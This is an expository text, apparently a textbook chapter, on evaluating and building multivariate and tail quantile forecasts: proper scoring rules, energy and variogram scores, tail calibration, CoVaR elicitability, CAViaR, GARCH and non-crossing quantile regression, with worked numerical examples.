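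The accuracy lost by fitting a normal distribution to heavy-tailed data depends on how far into the tail the forecast reaches. Suppose the data follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and a forecaster with unlimited data fits a normal. The estimated 99% quantile is 4.03, while the true one is 4.54. Outcomes exceed the estimate on 1.4% of days instead of 1%, which many users would tolerate. At the 99.9% level, the estimate is 5.35 and the true quantile is 10.21, so outcomes exceed the estimate six times as often as they should.

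A mistake in modeling the tails is harder to detect with several series than with one, where a long enough record will reveal it. If a model of two series has correct marginals and a normal copula with correlation 0.5, both series exceed their 99% quantiles on an average of 1.3 days in 1,000. Under a Student-t copula with the same correlation and 3 degrees of freedom, the average is about 3 days. A sample with two such days fits either model about equally well.

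## Choosing how the forecast will be scored and tested

A normal copula and a Student-t copula can fit the same sample about equally well, so the choice between two joint forecasts may depend on the score used to compare them. The score also affects the forecasts, because many models are trained by minimising one. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, retrained two neural networks under several scores and found that the choice of score could change how well the networks performed. They treat selecting the score as part of specifying the model. A forecaster should therefore settle on a score before knowing which model it will favour.

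### Proper scores

A score $S(F,y)$ is a penalty for issuing the forecast $F$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$. It is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution $G$:

$$E_{Y\sim G}\,S(G,Y)\;\le\;E_{Y\sim G}\,S(F,Y)\quad\text{for every } F .$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution minimizes the expected score. Under a proper score, forecasters cannot expect to gain by reporting anything other than what they believe.

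It is easy to invent a score that fails this condition. CRPS has a third form besides the two integrals given earlier:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12 E|X-X'| ,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Suppose someone drops the second term and scores forecasts by their average distance from the outcome. When a shop's demand is equally likely to be any number of crates from 1 to 10, the true distribution then scores 3.3 on average, while a forecast of exactly 5.5 scores 2.5. The rule rewards false certainty. The second term gives the true distribution a credit of 1.65 for its spread, which brings it down to 1.65 and puts it ahead.

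CRPS is strictly proper for a single series. Pinball loss at level 0.95 is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the right 0.95 quantile reaches the minimum expected loss. This is an advantage when only that quantile matters. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) simulated standard normal outcomes and compared four flawed forecasts of them: one with its mean 0.255 too high, one too wide, one too narrow, and one with a Student-t shape. All four had similar expected CRPS, but the Student-t forecast had the best pinball loss at level 0.75 and the biased forecast had the best at level 0.95. Under a strictly proper score, only the true distribution gets the best expected score, but real forecasts are never exactly right, and strictly proper scores can rank flawed forecasts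 differently. Someone who needs the 0.95 quantile should compare forecasts by their pinball loss at that level.

### Scores that respond to dependence

A simple score for several series is the sum of their pinball losses or CRPS values. This sum is proper, but it depends only on the marginal forecasts, so it cannot distinguish joint forecasts that have the same marginals but different dependence between the series. It also gives the most weight to the series with the largest values, unless the forecaster first divides each series by a fixed measure of its scale.

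The energy score extends CRPS to vectors by replacing the absolute difference with the straight-line distance between two points:

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=E\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12E\lVert X-X'\rVert .$$

Here $y$ is the vector of outcomes for all series, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws of the whole vector. The forecaster can compute both terms by averaging distances over sample paths, without a formula for the joint distribution. The energy score is strictly proper for distributions with finite means.

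The variogram score compares the gaps between pairs of series with the gaps that the forecast implied:

$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F,y)=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\Big(E|X_i-X_j|^p-|y_i-y_j|^p\Big)^2 .$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ let the user emphasise certain pairs, and the power $p$ is often 0.5. Pic and colleagues count every pair twice, so their values are double those from this formula. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper.

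Suppose two series are always either both +1 or both −1, with equal probability. The correct joint forecast puts probability one half on each of those two points. A forecast that treats the series as independent puts one quarter on each of the four combinations. By symmetry, we only need to work out the scores when both outcomes are +1.

For either series alone, a draw is equally likely to be 0 or 2 away from the outcome, and the same is true of the distance between two draws. Both distances average 1, so CRPS is $1-\tfrac12=0.5$ for both forecasts. For the energy score, draws from the right forecast are equally likely to be 0 or $2\sqrt2$ from the outcome, which averages 1.41. The distance between two draws has the same average, so the score is half of that, 0.71. Draws from the independent forecast are equally likely to be at distance 0, 2, 2 or $2\sqrt2$, which averages 1.71 and gives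 a score of 0.85. For the variogram score, the right forecast scores 0 because the gap between the series is always zero in both the forecast and the outcome. The independent forecast has an average root gap of $\tfrac12\sqrt2$, which is squared to give a score of 0.5.

The table adds two forecasts. One has the right pattern but puts both series 10 too high. The other puts the first series at +2 or −2 and the second always at 0, so only the total is right.

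| Average score | Right pattern | Independent | Both 10 too high | Only the total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS per series | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 1.00 |
| Energy score | 0.71 | 0.85 | 13.44 | 1.29 |
| Variogram score | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.00 |
| CRPS of the total | 1.00 | 1.25 | 19.00 | 1.00 |

Only the energy score puts the right forecast strictly ahead of all three others.

### Energy score or variogram score

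Despite that table, many researchers distrust the energy score. According to Pic and colleagues, Pinson and Tastu argued in 2013 that it is more sensitive to errors in the mean than to errors in the variance or the dependence, and that it discriminates less well as the number of series grows. Scheuerer and Hamill confirmed the weak sensitivity to dependence in 2015 and proposed the variogram score to address it. They reasoned that univariate scores can already check the marginals, so a multivariate score should concentrate on the dependence between series.

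Scores are usually compared by the percentage by which a mistake in the forecast raises their expected value. If two jointly normal series have correlation 0.2, a forecast that treats them as independent raises the expected energy score by 0.13% and the expected variogram score, with power 0.5, by 1.8%. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) reran Pinson and Tastu's experiment and found the same pattern for the energy score, and a change of about 25% for the variogram score in one setting.

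But the percentage change in a score is a poor guide to whether the score can distinguish two forecasts, because the difference between their scores also varies from day to day. For the energy score, both the percentage change and this variation are small. In the example with correlation 0.2, the expected difference reaches 1.645 standard errors, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level, after a little over 300 observations with the energy score and nearly 600 with the variogram score. So with two series, the energy score needs less data, even though its percentage change is fourteen times smaller. Statistical power, the probability that a test finds a difference that exists, is a better basis for comparing scores. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte et al., 2023) uses power to map where five proper scores are reliable across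 19 types of forecast error.

The evidence against the energy score is stronger when there are many series. Pic and colleagues simulated 500 observations of a 20 × 20 grid and compared forecasts that had the right marginals but the wrong spatial dependence. The variogram score distinguished the true forecast from all the wrong ones, and worked best with a small power such as 0.5. The energy score over all 400 points did not significantly detect errors in how smoothly values varied across the grid. Averaging energy scores over small patches of the grid did detect these errors, but less clearly than the variogram score did. Part of the difference may come from computation, because the experiment used exact formulas for the variogram score but estimated the energy score from only 100 draws per forecast.

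Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, also favour the variogram score with power 0.5. In their simulations, based on historical commodity prices, currencies and interest rates, this score outperformed the energy score and two other variogram scores.

The variogram score also misses some errors, including some that matter a great deal for tails. Adding the same amount to every series doesn't change the sizes of the gaps between them, which is why the forecast that was 10 too high scored a perfect zero. Reversing the sign of every series doesn't change them either. If the marginals are symmetric, a forecast in which series crash together but boom separately therefore has the same expected variogram score as one in which they boom together but crash separately, a difference that would matter to a bank.

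Errors in the variances and the correlation can also cancel in the variogram score. Suppose that two jointly normal series each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, so the gap between them has variance 1. A forecast that treats them as independent, each with variance 0.5, implies the same distribution for the gap, so its expected variogram score matches that of the true distribution. The variogram score is therefore safe only alongside a check of the marginals. The energy score does not have this weakness in theory, so it makes sense to report both, along with the CRPS for each series. If two forecasts have similar CRPS but very different variogram scores, they probably differ in how they model the dependence between series.

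### Scoring the total or the maximum

A forecaster who knows what the forecast is for can often avoid this dispute. Pic and colleagues prove that a proper score remains proper if the same function is first applied to both the forecast and the outcome. Weighted sums of proper scores are also proper. The variogram score uses both results, since it adds up squared errors for transformed pairs. This approach is easy to use with sample paths. The manager of the shared warehouse can score the 0.9 quantile of the simulated totals with pinball loss, and the owner of the van that serves the busier shop can do the same with the maximum. For a heat warning that covers several cities, the function could be the share of cities above a threshold.

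Such scores are easy to interpret, but they ignore whatever the function discards. In the machine-learning literature, CRPS of the sum of all series has become a popular way to rank joint forecasts. *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022) argues that this score overlooks performance on each series, and shows on real data that a dummy model resembling random noise can beat a leading model on it. In the last column of the table, for example, the forecasts for both series are wrong, but the errors cancel in the total. These errors don't matter to the warehouse manager, but anyone who wants to use the forecasts for the separate shops should look for other scores when a benchmark reports only this one.

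### What scores can't settle about tails

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Let $G$ be the true distribution, $F$ a distribution with a heavier tail, and $F_\lambda=\lambda F+(1-\lambda)G$ a forecast that mixes in a small share $\lambda$ of $F$. Let $\bar S(A,B)$ be the expected score of forecast $A$ when outcomes come from $B$.

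If outcomes came from $F_\lambda$, propriety would mean that $F_\lambda$ scores no worse than $G$:

$$\lambda\bar S(F_\lambda,F)+(1-\lambda)\bar S(F_\lambda,G)\;\le\;\lambda\bar S(G,F)+(1-\lambda)\bar S(G,G).$$

Propriety also means that $\bar S(F_\lambda,F)\ge\bar S(F,F)$. Substituting this and rearranging gives

$$0\;\le\;\bar S(F_\lambda,G)-\bar S(G,G)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\Big(\bar S(G,F)-\bar S(F,F)\Big).$$

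The right-hand side shrinks to zero with $\lambda$. But for any positive $\lambda$, however small, $F$ eventually dominates the far tail of the forecast.

For example, suppose the true distribution is standard normal, but the forecast gives 0.1% weight to a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the rest to the standard normal. This error raises the expected CRPS by less than one part in ten million and moves the 99% quantile only from 2.326 to 2.328. But it moves the level that outcomes exceed once in a million days from 4.75 to 10.2.

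Brehmer and Strokorb's argument also applies to joint tails, including a measure of how much faster joint exceedances become rare than single ones as the threshold rises. A forecaster cannot rely on average scores to establish whether extremes in two series keep occurring together at ever higher thresholds.

This matters more for decisions that depend on more extreme outcomes. As Brehmer and Strokorb note, users often want a high quantile, not the limiting shape of the tail, and a quantile does have a proper score. In the example, a bank that needs the 99% quantile is almost unaffected. An insurer that extrapolates to a once-in-a-million event could be badly wrong, and more data would help only slowly. In 10,000 days, the mixture would produce only about 0.08 outcomes above 5 on average, so nearly all samples from the two distributions would look alike.

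### Scoring only the extreme days

Scoring only the days on which something extreme happened introduces a bias, which Lerch and colleagues named the forecaster's dilemma in 2017. Suppose a river has a 5% chance of flooding each day, independent of other days. One forecaster gives a 5% probability every day, and another always gives 100%. Under the squared error of the probability, where lower is better, the first scores 0.90 on flood days and the second scores zero. Over all days, the first averages about 0.05 and the second 0.95. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) describes the resulting incentive to issue forecasts more extreme than the forecaster believes.

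Selecting days by their outcome biases the score. A proper score stays proper if the days are selected by something everyone knew when the forecast was made, such as a storm warning or high volatility the day before.

Weighted scores concentrate on the tail without dropping any days. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the part of the integral above a fixed threshold $q$:

$$\int_q^\infty\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx .$$

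This is the same as raising every value below $q$ to $q$, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computing the ordinary CRPS. The alarmist gains nothing, because on a calm day the score still penalizes any probability that the forecast put above $q$. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) introduces weighted versions of the energy and variogram scores, which apply the same idea to several series at once. Weighted scores are useful for comparing forecasts above a threshold that the data reach fairly often. But they are still proper scores, so Brehmer and Strokorb's result also applies to them.

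Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, prove that using a whole class of scores doesn't avoid the problem either. They propose checking the tail directly, with two conditions. The first concerns how often extremes occur: outcomes should exceed a high threshold $t$ about as often as the forecasts implied on average. The second concerns how severe they are. The forecast distribution of the excess over $t$, given that there is one, is

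$$F_t(x)=\frac{F(t+x)-F(t)}{1-F(t)} .$$

If the forecasts are right, the values $F_t(Y-t)$ on exceedance days should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Formally, both conditions must hold in the limit as $t$ rises.

Each condition can hold without the other. A forecast that halves every probability in the tail has the right distribution of excesses but predicts half as many exceedances as occur. Allen and colleagues also construct a forecaster whose exceedance probabilities are right on average but who has no information about which days are volatile. The largest outcomes come on volatile days, when this forecaster greatly underestimates their size.

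Tail calibration checks a single forecast and does not rank several. A forecast that never changes can pass if its tail matches the long-run distribution, even though it is useless for spotting dangerous days. The method also handles only one series at a time, so to check a joint forecast, one would apply it to a single quantity such as the total or the maximum. Because a real sample has a largest value, the user can check calibration only up to some finite threshold.

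Bladt and Øhlenschlæger also rank models by score, but they score ratios of large observations. They divide each of the $k$ largest observations by a threshold, the $(k+1)$-th largest. For heavy-tailed data, these ratios approximately follow a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a ratio above $x$ is $x^{-1/\gamma}$, where the tail index $\gamma$ is larger for heavier tails. A ratio above 2 has probability 12.5% when $\gamma=1/3$ and 6.25% when $\gamma=1/4$. Each model implies a value of $\gamma$, and the method scores the corresponding Pareto distribution against the observed ratios. The threshold rises as the sample grows, so in the limit the score depends only on the tail index.

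This allows a ranking of tail indices, which a score with a fixed threshold doesn't guarantee. But the theory requires independent observations from one heavy-tailed distribution, whereas daily forecasts are made because the distribution changes. The paper examines changes of scale only by simulation, and it applies the method to insurance claims. For a set of correlated series, the method could help choose the tail of each marginal distribution, but it doesn't yet assess whether the series' extremes coincide.

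### Quantities that no single score can rank

Users sometimes need to score a single number rather than a whole distribution. A regulator, for example, may receive only one number from each bank, such as its VaR. Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures*, call such a quantity elicitable if it uniquely minimises the expected value of some score. The mean is elicitable through squared error, and a quantile through pinball loss. CVaR, the average loss beyond the VaR, is generally not elicitable alone, but it is elicitable jointly with VaR.

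CoVaR, the quantile of one series given distress in another, is even harder to score. Fissler and Hoga (2021), in *Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability*, define distress as a loss at or beyond the first series' own VaR, and prove that CoVaR is not elicitable because it lacks a property that every elicitable quantity has. If an elicitable quantity equals 10 under each of two distributions, it also equals 10 under any mixture of them, because 10 minimises the expected score under both distributions and the expected score under the mixture is a weighted average of those two scores.

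CoVaR violates this. Suppose that in a quiet year the banking system loses 10 on 8% of the days when a bank is in distress, meaning the bank's worst 5% of days, and nothing on all other days. The CoVaR at level 0.95 is 10, because the probability of a loss of 10 given distress is more than 5%. Suppose a turbulent year follows the same pattern, except that all the bank's losses are larger than any in the quiet year. Its CoVaR is also 10. In an equal mixture of the two years, the bank's worst 5% of days are the worst 10% of the turbulent year. The system can lose money on only half of those days, so the probability of a loss of 10 given distress falls to 4% and CoVaR drops to zero.

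Reporting the bank's VaR alongside its CoVaR makes it possible to test whether a pair of forecasts is right, but no single score ranks competing pairs. Fissler and Hoga therefore use two scores in a fixed order. They first compare the pinball loss of the VaR forecasts. If the VaR forecasts are equally good, they compare the pinball loss of the CoVaR forecasts, counting only days when the bank's loss exceeds its VaR forecast. Without this order, a forecaster could get a perfect CoVaR score by setting the VaR so high that no day counted.

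In real data the average VaR scores of two models are almost never exactly equal, so applying the order strictly would ignore CoVaR. Fissler and Hoga instead test the null hypothesis that the VaR forecasts are equally good and the new model's CoVaR forecasts are no better than the benchmark's. They recommend repeating the comparison with the better VaR model in both forecasts if the VaR forecasts differ clearly.

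They tried this on the German DAX index given distress in the US S&P 500, using 4,193 daily forecasts with the VaR and CoVaR levels both at 0.95. The benchmark combined a GARCH model with a normal copula. The alternative combined a GARCH model that treats gains and losses differently with a Student-t copula. The S&P 500 exceeded its VaR on 213 days under the benchmark and 218 under the alternative, against an expected 210. On those days, the DAX exceeded its CoVaR 15 times under the benchmark and 16 under the alternative. The alternative scored better, with a p-value of 2.9%. Since the two models also differed in their marginals, this result alone doesn't show that the copula improved the scores.

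The sample covers about twenty years of trading, but only about 200 of those days count towards the CoVaR comparison. Bank regulators assess VaR over one year, or roughly 250 days. If the forecast were correct, one would expect about 12 days of distress in that time and fewer than one CoVaR exceedance. Fissler and Hoga consider one year too short for assessing CoVaR, which seems right.

### An order for the tests

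Scores compare forecasts with each other, but the forecast with the best score may still be poor, so it also needs to be tested against the outcomes. Pic and colleagues describe the usual practice as evaluating simple quantities first, then marginal distributions, then dependence. This order suits tail quantiles well because an error in the forecast for one series can look like an error in dependence.

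The first test is whether each series' hit rate, the share of days on which the outcome exceeds the 99% quantile, is about 1%. In 1,000 days a correct forecast has 10 exceedances on average, and a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the forecast at 16 or more. The test is weak because if the true rate is 1.4%, as for a normal distribution fitted to heavy-tailed data, it detects the error only about a third of the time. With ten series, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each to 0.5%.

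The hits should also be independent over time. A 95% quantile forecast that never changes may have exactly the expected 50 hits in 1,000 days, but all within one crisis. If hits are independent, only about 2.5 of those 50 should come the day after another hit. Fissler and Hoga give the general condition that nothing the forecaster knew the day before should help to predict a hit. In practice, one checks a few candidate predictors, such as yesterday's hit, recent volatility and the forecast itself.

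Including the forecast itself guards against an old trick. Someone who issues an absurdly high quantile on 95% of days and an absurdly low one on the rest, chosen at random, gets the right hit rate and independent hits. But every hit falls on a day with a low forecast, and the pinball loss is enormous. (Forecasts for several days ahead need more care. If a new ten-day forecast comes out every day, the periods overlap, and even perfect forecasts will have clusters of hits.)

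Joint hits are worth counting only then, because their expected number also depends on the marginals. Fissler and Hoga criticise an earlier test that counts only the days when a bank exceeds its VaR and the system exceeds its CoVaR. This count can be right even when both forecasts are wrong. At levels of 0.95, joint hits should occur on 0.25% of days, but they also occur on 0.25% of days if the bank's VaR is really its 97.5% quantile and the system's CoVaR is really a 90% quantile.

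Pairs of series have few joint hits, as the counts for jointly normal series showed, but a larger group provides more evidence. The forecaster can count how many series exceed their 95% quantiles each day and compare the counts with those in the sample paths. With ten series, the average count is 0.5 a day whatever the dependence, but dependence changes how often many series exceed together. If the series are independent, three or more do so on about 11 or 12 days in 1,000, whereas if they move in lockstep, all ten do so on 50 days in 1,000.

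The last score measures the error on the quantity behind the decision, which for the shared warehouse is the 0.9 quantile of total demand. To compare two models, the forecaster uses the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average daily difference in pinball loss by its standard error, adjusted for correlation between nearby days. Suppose that North and South always sell the same amount. A model with the right dependence then sets the stock at 18 crates, which has an expected pinball loss of 0.90. Assuming independence gives 16 crates and a loss of 1.10, and assuming perfect opposition gives 11 crates and a loss of 2.50.

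## Forecasting the quantiles of each series

A forecast of total demand at North and South requires a marginal forecast for each shop, and an error in either carries over into the total. Some methods fit an equation directly to each quantile by minimising pinball loss, while others model the whole distribution and calculate the quantiles from it. Economists disagree about which approach forecasts better, for both financial losses and GDP growth.

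### Quantile autoregression

An ordinary first-order autoregression forecasts today's value as a constant plus a fixed multiple of yesterday's. Yesterday's value then moves the whole distribution up or down without changing its spread or shape. Koenker and Xiao, in *Quantile autoregression*, let the constant and the multiple vary with the quantile level:

$$Q(\tau\mid y_{t-1})=\theta_0(\tau)+\theta_1(\tau)\,y_{t-1}.$$

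For each quantile level, the forecaster estimates the model by finding the two coefficients that minimise the total pinball loss over the sample. Each additional lag adds a term to the model.

The same equation can simulate the series. Each day's value is $y_t=\theta_0(U)+\theta_1(U)\,y_{t-1}$, where $U$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, new each day, and sets both coefficients. In one of Koenker and Xiao's examples, $\theta_0(u)$ is the standard normal quantile and $\theta_1(u)=0.85+0.25u$. Here $\theta_1(U)$ exceeds one whenever $U$ is above 0.6, and a series with a constant coefficient that large would explode. This series is stationary because the average of $\theta_1(U)^2$ is about 0.96, and stationarity only requires that average to be below one.

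Koenker and Xiao fitted the model to 699 weekly US petrol prices from 1990 to 2004. Their measure of persistence, the sum of the lag coefficients, rose steadily from 0.948 at level 0.1 to 1.047 at level 0.9, and a test rejected the hypothesis that it was the same at every level. Prices tended to return to their average in weeks with a large downward shock but not in weeks with a large upward shock, and an ordinary autoregression would have averaged these two patterns.

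### CAViaR

A few lags are not enough for financial returns, whose volatility stays high for weeks after a shock. The sample quantile of the past year's returns uses more history, but it gives a very bad day full weight for a year and then none, so VaR can drop sharply on the anniversary. Engle and Manganelli (2004), in *CAViaR*, use yesterday's quantile to summarise the past. (The name stands for conditional autoregressive value at risk.) Their asymmetric-slope equation is

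$$\mathrm{VaR}_t=\beta_1+\beta_2\,\mathrm{VaR}_{t-1}+\beta_3\max(r_{t-1},0)+\beta_4\max(-r_{t-1},0),$$

where $r$ is the daily return in percent and VaR is a positive number.

For the 5% VaR of the S&P 500, they estimated coefficients of 0.0378, 0.9025, 0.0377 and 0.2871. Suppose that yesterday's VaR was 1.5% and the index fell by 2%. Today's VaR is then

$$0.0378+0.9025\times1.5+0.2871\times2=1.97 .$$

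VaR is 1.97 after the fall, but would have been 1.47 after a rise of 2% and 1.39 after no change, so losses raise VaR much more than gains do. If the index doesn't move on the day after the fall, VaR eases to 1.81, and the effect of the fall halves about every seven trading days.

To estimate the coefficients, the forecaster runs the equation through the whole sample with each trial set, starting from the sample quantile of the first 300 days, and adds up the pinball loss. Since each VaR depends on the one before, the total loss can have several local minima. Engle and Manganelli tried 100,000 random sets of coefficients for this equation and started a numerical search from the best 15. Sign conventions differ between papers. Lacava (2026), in *Modeling and Forecasting Tail Risk Spillovers*, writes VaR as a negative return, which reverses the signs of the constant and the coefficient on gains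 but leaves the coefficient on losses positive.

Engle and Manganelli compared this equation with three others. The symmetric version uses the absolute return. The indirect GARCH version works with squares:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_t=\sqrt{\beta_1+\beta_2\,\mathrm{VaR}_{t-1}^2+\beta_3\,r_{t-1}^2}.$$

The adaptive version ignores the size of the return. At the 5% level, it raises VaR by roughly $0.95\beta_1$ after an exceedance and lowers it by $0.05\beta_1$ on any other day. They estimated all four on 2,892 days of returns and tested them on the next 500, which ended in April 1999. These are the shares of test days on which losses exceeded the 5% VaR:

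| Equation | General Motors | IBM | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 4.8% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Asymmetric slope | 5.0% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Indirect GARCH | 4.6% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| Adaptive | 6.0% | 5.0% | 4.6% |

They also tested whether past hits or the forecast itself could predict the next hit. For the S&P 500, only the adaptive equation passed at the 1% significance level. The asymmetric-slope equation in the worked example failed, even though it had fitted the earlier data best. Engle and Manganelli suggest that a burst of volatility near the end of the sample caused the failure. For the 1% VaR, however, the adaptive equation failed for all three series and the others passed, so a good equation at one VaR level may be a poor choice at another.

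### Reading quantiles off a volatility model

A GARCH model describes the spread of returns and leaves the quantiles to follow from it. With an average return of zero, it has the form

$$r_t=\sigma_t z_t,\qquad \sigma_t^2=\omega+\alpha r_{t-1}^2+\beta\sigma_{t-1}^2,\qquad Q_t(\tau)=\sigma_t\,q_z(\tau),$$

where the shocks $z_t$ are independent draws from one distribution with variance 1, and $q_z(\tau)$ is that distribution's quantile. The forecaster usually chooses a normal or Student-t distribution for the shocks and estimates the parameters by maximum likelihood, which uses every return in the sample.

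With $\omega=0.05$, $\alpha=0.10$, $\beta=0.85$ and a current variance of 1, a loss of 3% raises the next day's variance to 1.8 and its standard deviation to 1.34. The 95% and 99% quantiles of the loss are then 2.21 and 3.12 if the shocks are normal, and 1.82 and 3.52 if they follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The heavier-tailed distribution gives a lower quantile at 95% but a higher one at 99%, so the choice of distribution matters even when the variance is the same.

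The loss multiplies every quantile by 1.34, whatever distribution the forecaster chooses. Engle and Manganelli reject the assumption that every quantile scales by the same factor, objecting that volatility models make extreme losses follow the same process as ordinary returns.

The two approaches are closer than that objection suggests. If the VaR is always 1.645 standard deviations, squaring it and substituting the GARCH equation gives

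$$\mathrm{VaR}_t^2=0.135+0.85\,\mathrm{VaR}_{t-1}^2+0.271\,r_{t-1}^2 ,$$

which is the indirect GARCH version of CAViaR. The difference lies in how the forecaster estimates the coefficients, either from the likelihood of all returns or from pinball loss at one level. The second method lets the coefficients differ between the 1% and 5% tails, at the cost of relying on less information about each.

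According to *Conditional Quantile Estimation for GARCH Models*, Koenker and Zhao assumed in 1996 that the standard deviation is a linear function of recent absolute returns. Every quantile is then also linear in those absolute returns, so ordinary quantile regression can estimate it. The model needs many lags to capture persistent volatility. GARCH and CAViaR avoid this by using the previous day's estimate to compute each new one.

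### Models trained at many levels

Machine-learning forecasters often train a single model to output quantiles at $K$ levels. With inputs $x_t$, such as recent sales, the weekday and the weather forecast, they choose the parameters $w$ to minimise

$$\sum_t\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_{\tau_k}\big(y_t-g_k(x_t;w)\big).$$

If the model is a neural network, all quantile levels share most of its parameters, so the features it learns for the middle of the distribution are also available for the tails.

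Training a large network isn't always necessary. De Leon, Prado and Sansó (2026), in *Bayesian Quantile Deep Echo State Networks for Nonlinear Time Series*, pass the inputs through a network with fixed random connections, then fit a linear quantile regression to the network's internal states. They tested their model against PriceFM, a pretrained neural network for European electricity prices, in 38 regions over three periods. Their model had the lower average pinball loss in 66 of the 114 cases and PriceFM in 36, while the other 12 were practically equal. The average loss was 6.83 euros per megawatt-hour for their model and 7.04 for PriceFM. However, their inputs included electricity load, solar and wind data that became available only after the forecast date, so the comparison doesn't show how well the model would perform in live use.

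A second application, to river flow, shows that a flexible model can have good coverage in the fitting period and poor coverage afterward. The model's 90% intervals contained 90.6% of outcomes in the fitting period but only 36% in the next 28 days. Those 28 forecasts all started from the same day, so their errors were probably related, and they are much weaker evidence than 28 independent tests would be.

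### When quantiles cross

Separate quantile regressions can put the 0.95 quantile below the 0.90 quantile, which implies a negative probability for the values in between. Koenker and Xiao's simulated series shows how this quantile crossing arises. The lines for levels 0.4 and 0.6 have intercepts of −0.25 and 0.25 and slopes of 0.95 and 1. They meet at $y_{t-1} = -10.1$, only about two standard deviations below the series' mean, and the 0.6 line is below the 0.4 line at lower values of $y_{t-1}$.

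Straight quantile lines with different slopes must cross, because the gap between them, $(a_2-a_1)+(b_2-b_1)x$, changes sign at some $x$. Bondell, Reich and Wang pointed out in 2010 that linear quantile functions that never cross on an unbounded domain must therefore be parallel. But if the lines are parallel, the regressors only shift the distribution, which removes most of the reason for using quantile regression. Koenker and Xiao accordingly treat linear quantile models as local approximations. When they modelled US short-term interest rates, some lines crossed at rates below 4%, and adding a quadratic term at low rates removed the crossings.

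The simplest repair is to sort the forecasts. Suppose that the forecast at level 0.90 is 12 crates and the forecast at level 0.95 is 11. To see what swapping them does, write pinball loss as

$$\rho_\tau(y-q)=\tau(y-q)+\max(q-y,0).$$

The swap leaves the sum of the second terms unchanged and lowers the sum of the first by $(0.95-0.90)\times(12-11)=0.05$. Sorting therefore reduces the total loss by 0.05 whatever demand turns out to be. De Leon and colleagues instead use isotonic regression, which finds the ordered values with the smallest squared distance from the original forecasts. Here it would set both quantiles to 11.5, which also reduces the total loss for every outcome.

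Sorting repairs the forecasts but not the coefficients behind them. To obtain coefficients that respect the order, Bondell and colleagues impose it as a constraint during estimation. If each regressor lies between −1 and 1, neighbouring quantiles cannot cross as long as

$$\alpha_q-\alpha_{q-1}\;\ge\;\sum_j\big|\beta_{q,j}-\beta_{q-1,j}\big| ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the intercept and $\beta_j$ the slope on regressor $j$. The right-hand side is the most that the differences in slope can narrow the gap. The condition also limits how far slopes can change between levels, and *Fused LASSO as Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2024) treats it as a penalty on those changes. A forecaster can strengthen the penalty to smooth the coefficients further than ordering alone requires. New data may still fall outside the assumed range, and the quantiles can cross there.

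Other models are monotone by design. A neural network can output the lowest quantile and then a series of positive gaps, for example $Q_k=Q_{k-1}+\log(1+e^{g_k})$. A GARCH model keeps its quantiles in order automatically, because it multiplies the quantiles of a single distribution by a positive number. A third option is to join yesterday's and today's values of one series with a copula. For a normal copula with correlation $\rho$ and a marginal distribution $F$,

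$$Q(\tau\mid y_{t-1})=F^{-1}\Big(\Phi\big(\rho\,\Phi^{-1}(F(y_{t-1}))+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)\Big).$$

This always increases with $\tau$. Unless $F$ is normal, the quantiles are curves in $y_{t-1}$, and these curves can stay in order everywhere without being parallel.

### Estimating the levels together

Papers often use "joint quantile estimation" to mean fitting many quantile levels of one series at once. This lets levels with few observations borrow information from neighbouring levels, since a hot day probably has a similar effect on the 0.95 and 0.90 quantiles. The result is still a marginal forecast, so North's manager could estimate 19 quantiles together and learn nothing about whether South will run out on the same day.

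*Joint Quantile Shrinkage* (Kohns and Szendrei, 2025) builds this into a Bayesian prior in which each level's slopes equal those of the level below plus a random change. The data determine the size of these changes, and if the changes shrink to zero, the quantile lines are parallel. In simulations with 300 observations, 67% to 75% of the quantiles were out of order in separate fits with flat priors, which do not restrain the coefficients. With the joint priors, at most 1.5% were out of order.

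Kohns and Szendrei then forecast euro-area industrial production and an index of financial stress, using monthly data from 1999 to 2018. They used a quantile vector autoregression, in which each series' quantiles depend on past values of both series. The table gives the average CRPS for the two series as a percentage of the average CRPS from separate fits with flat priors.

| Method | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
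|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits with shrinkage towards zero | 91.1% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Non-crossing constraint (Bondell and colleagues) | 87.2% | 86.6% | 85.9% |
| Joint shrinkage across levels | 86.3% | 86.6% | 85.7% |

The joint method reduces average CRPS by about 14%, but separate fits with ordinary shrinkage reduce it by 9%. The joint method's CRPS is about 5% lower than that of those separate fits, and the older non-crossing constraint does nearly as well. The average mostly reflects industrial production, whose CRPS one month ahead is about twenty times that of the stress index because the two are on different scales. For the stress index alone, the gains are 9% to 14%. These scores assess each series separately, so the gains are in the marginal forecasts.

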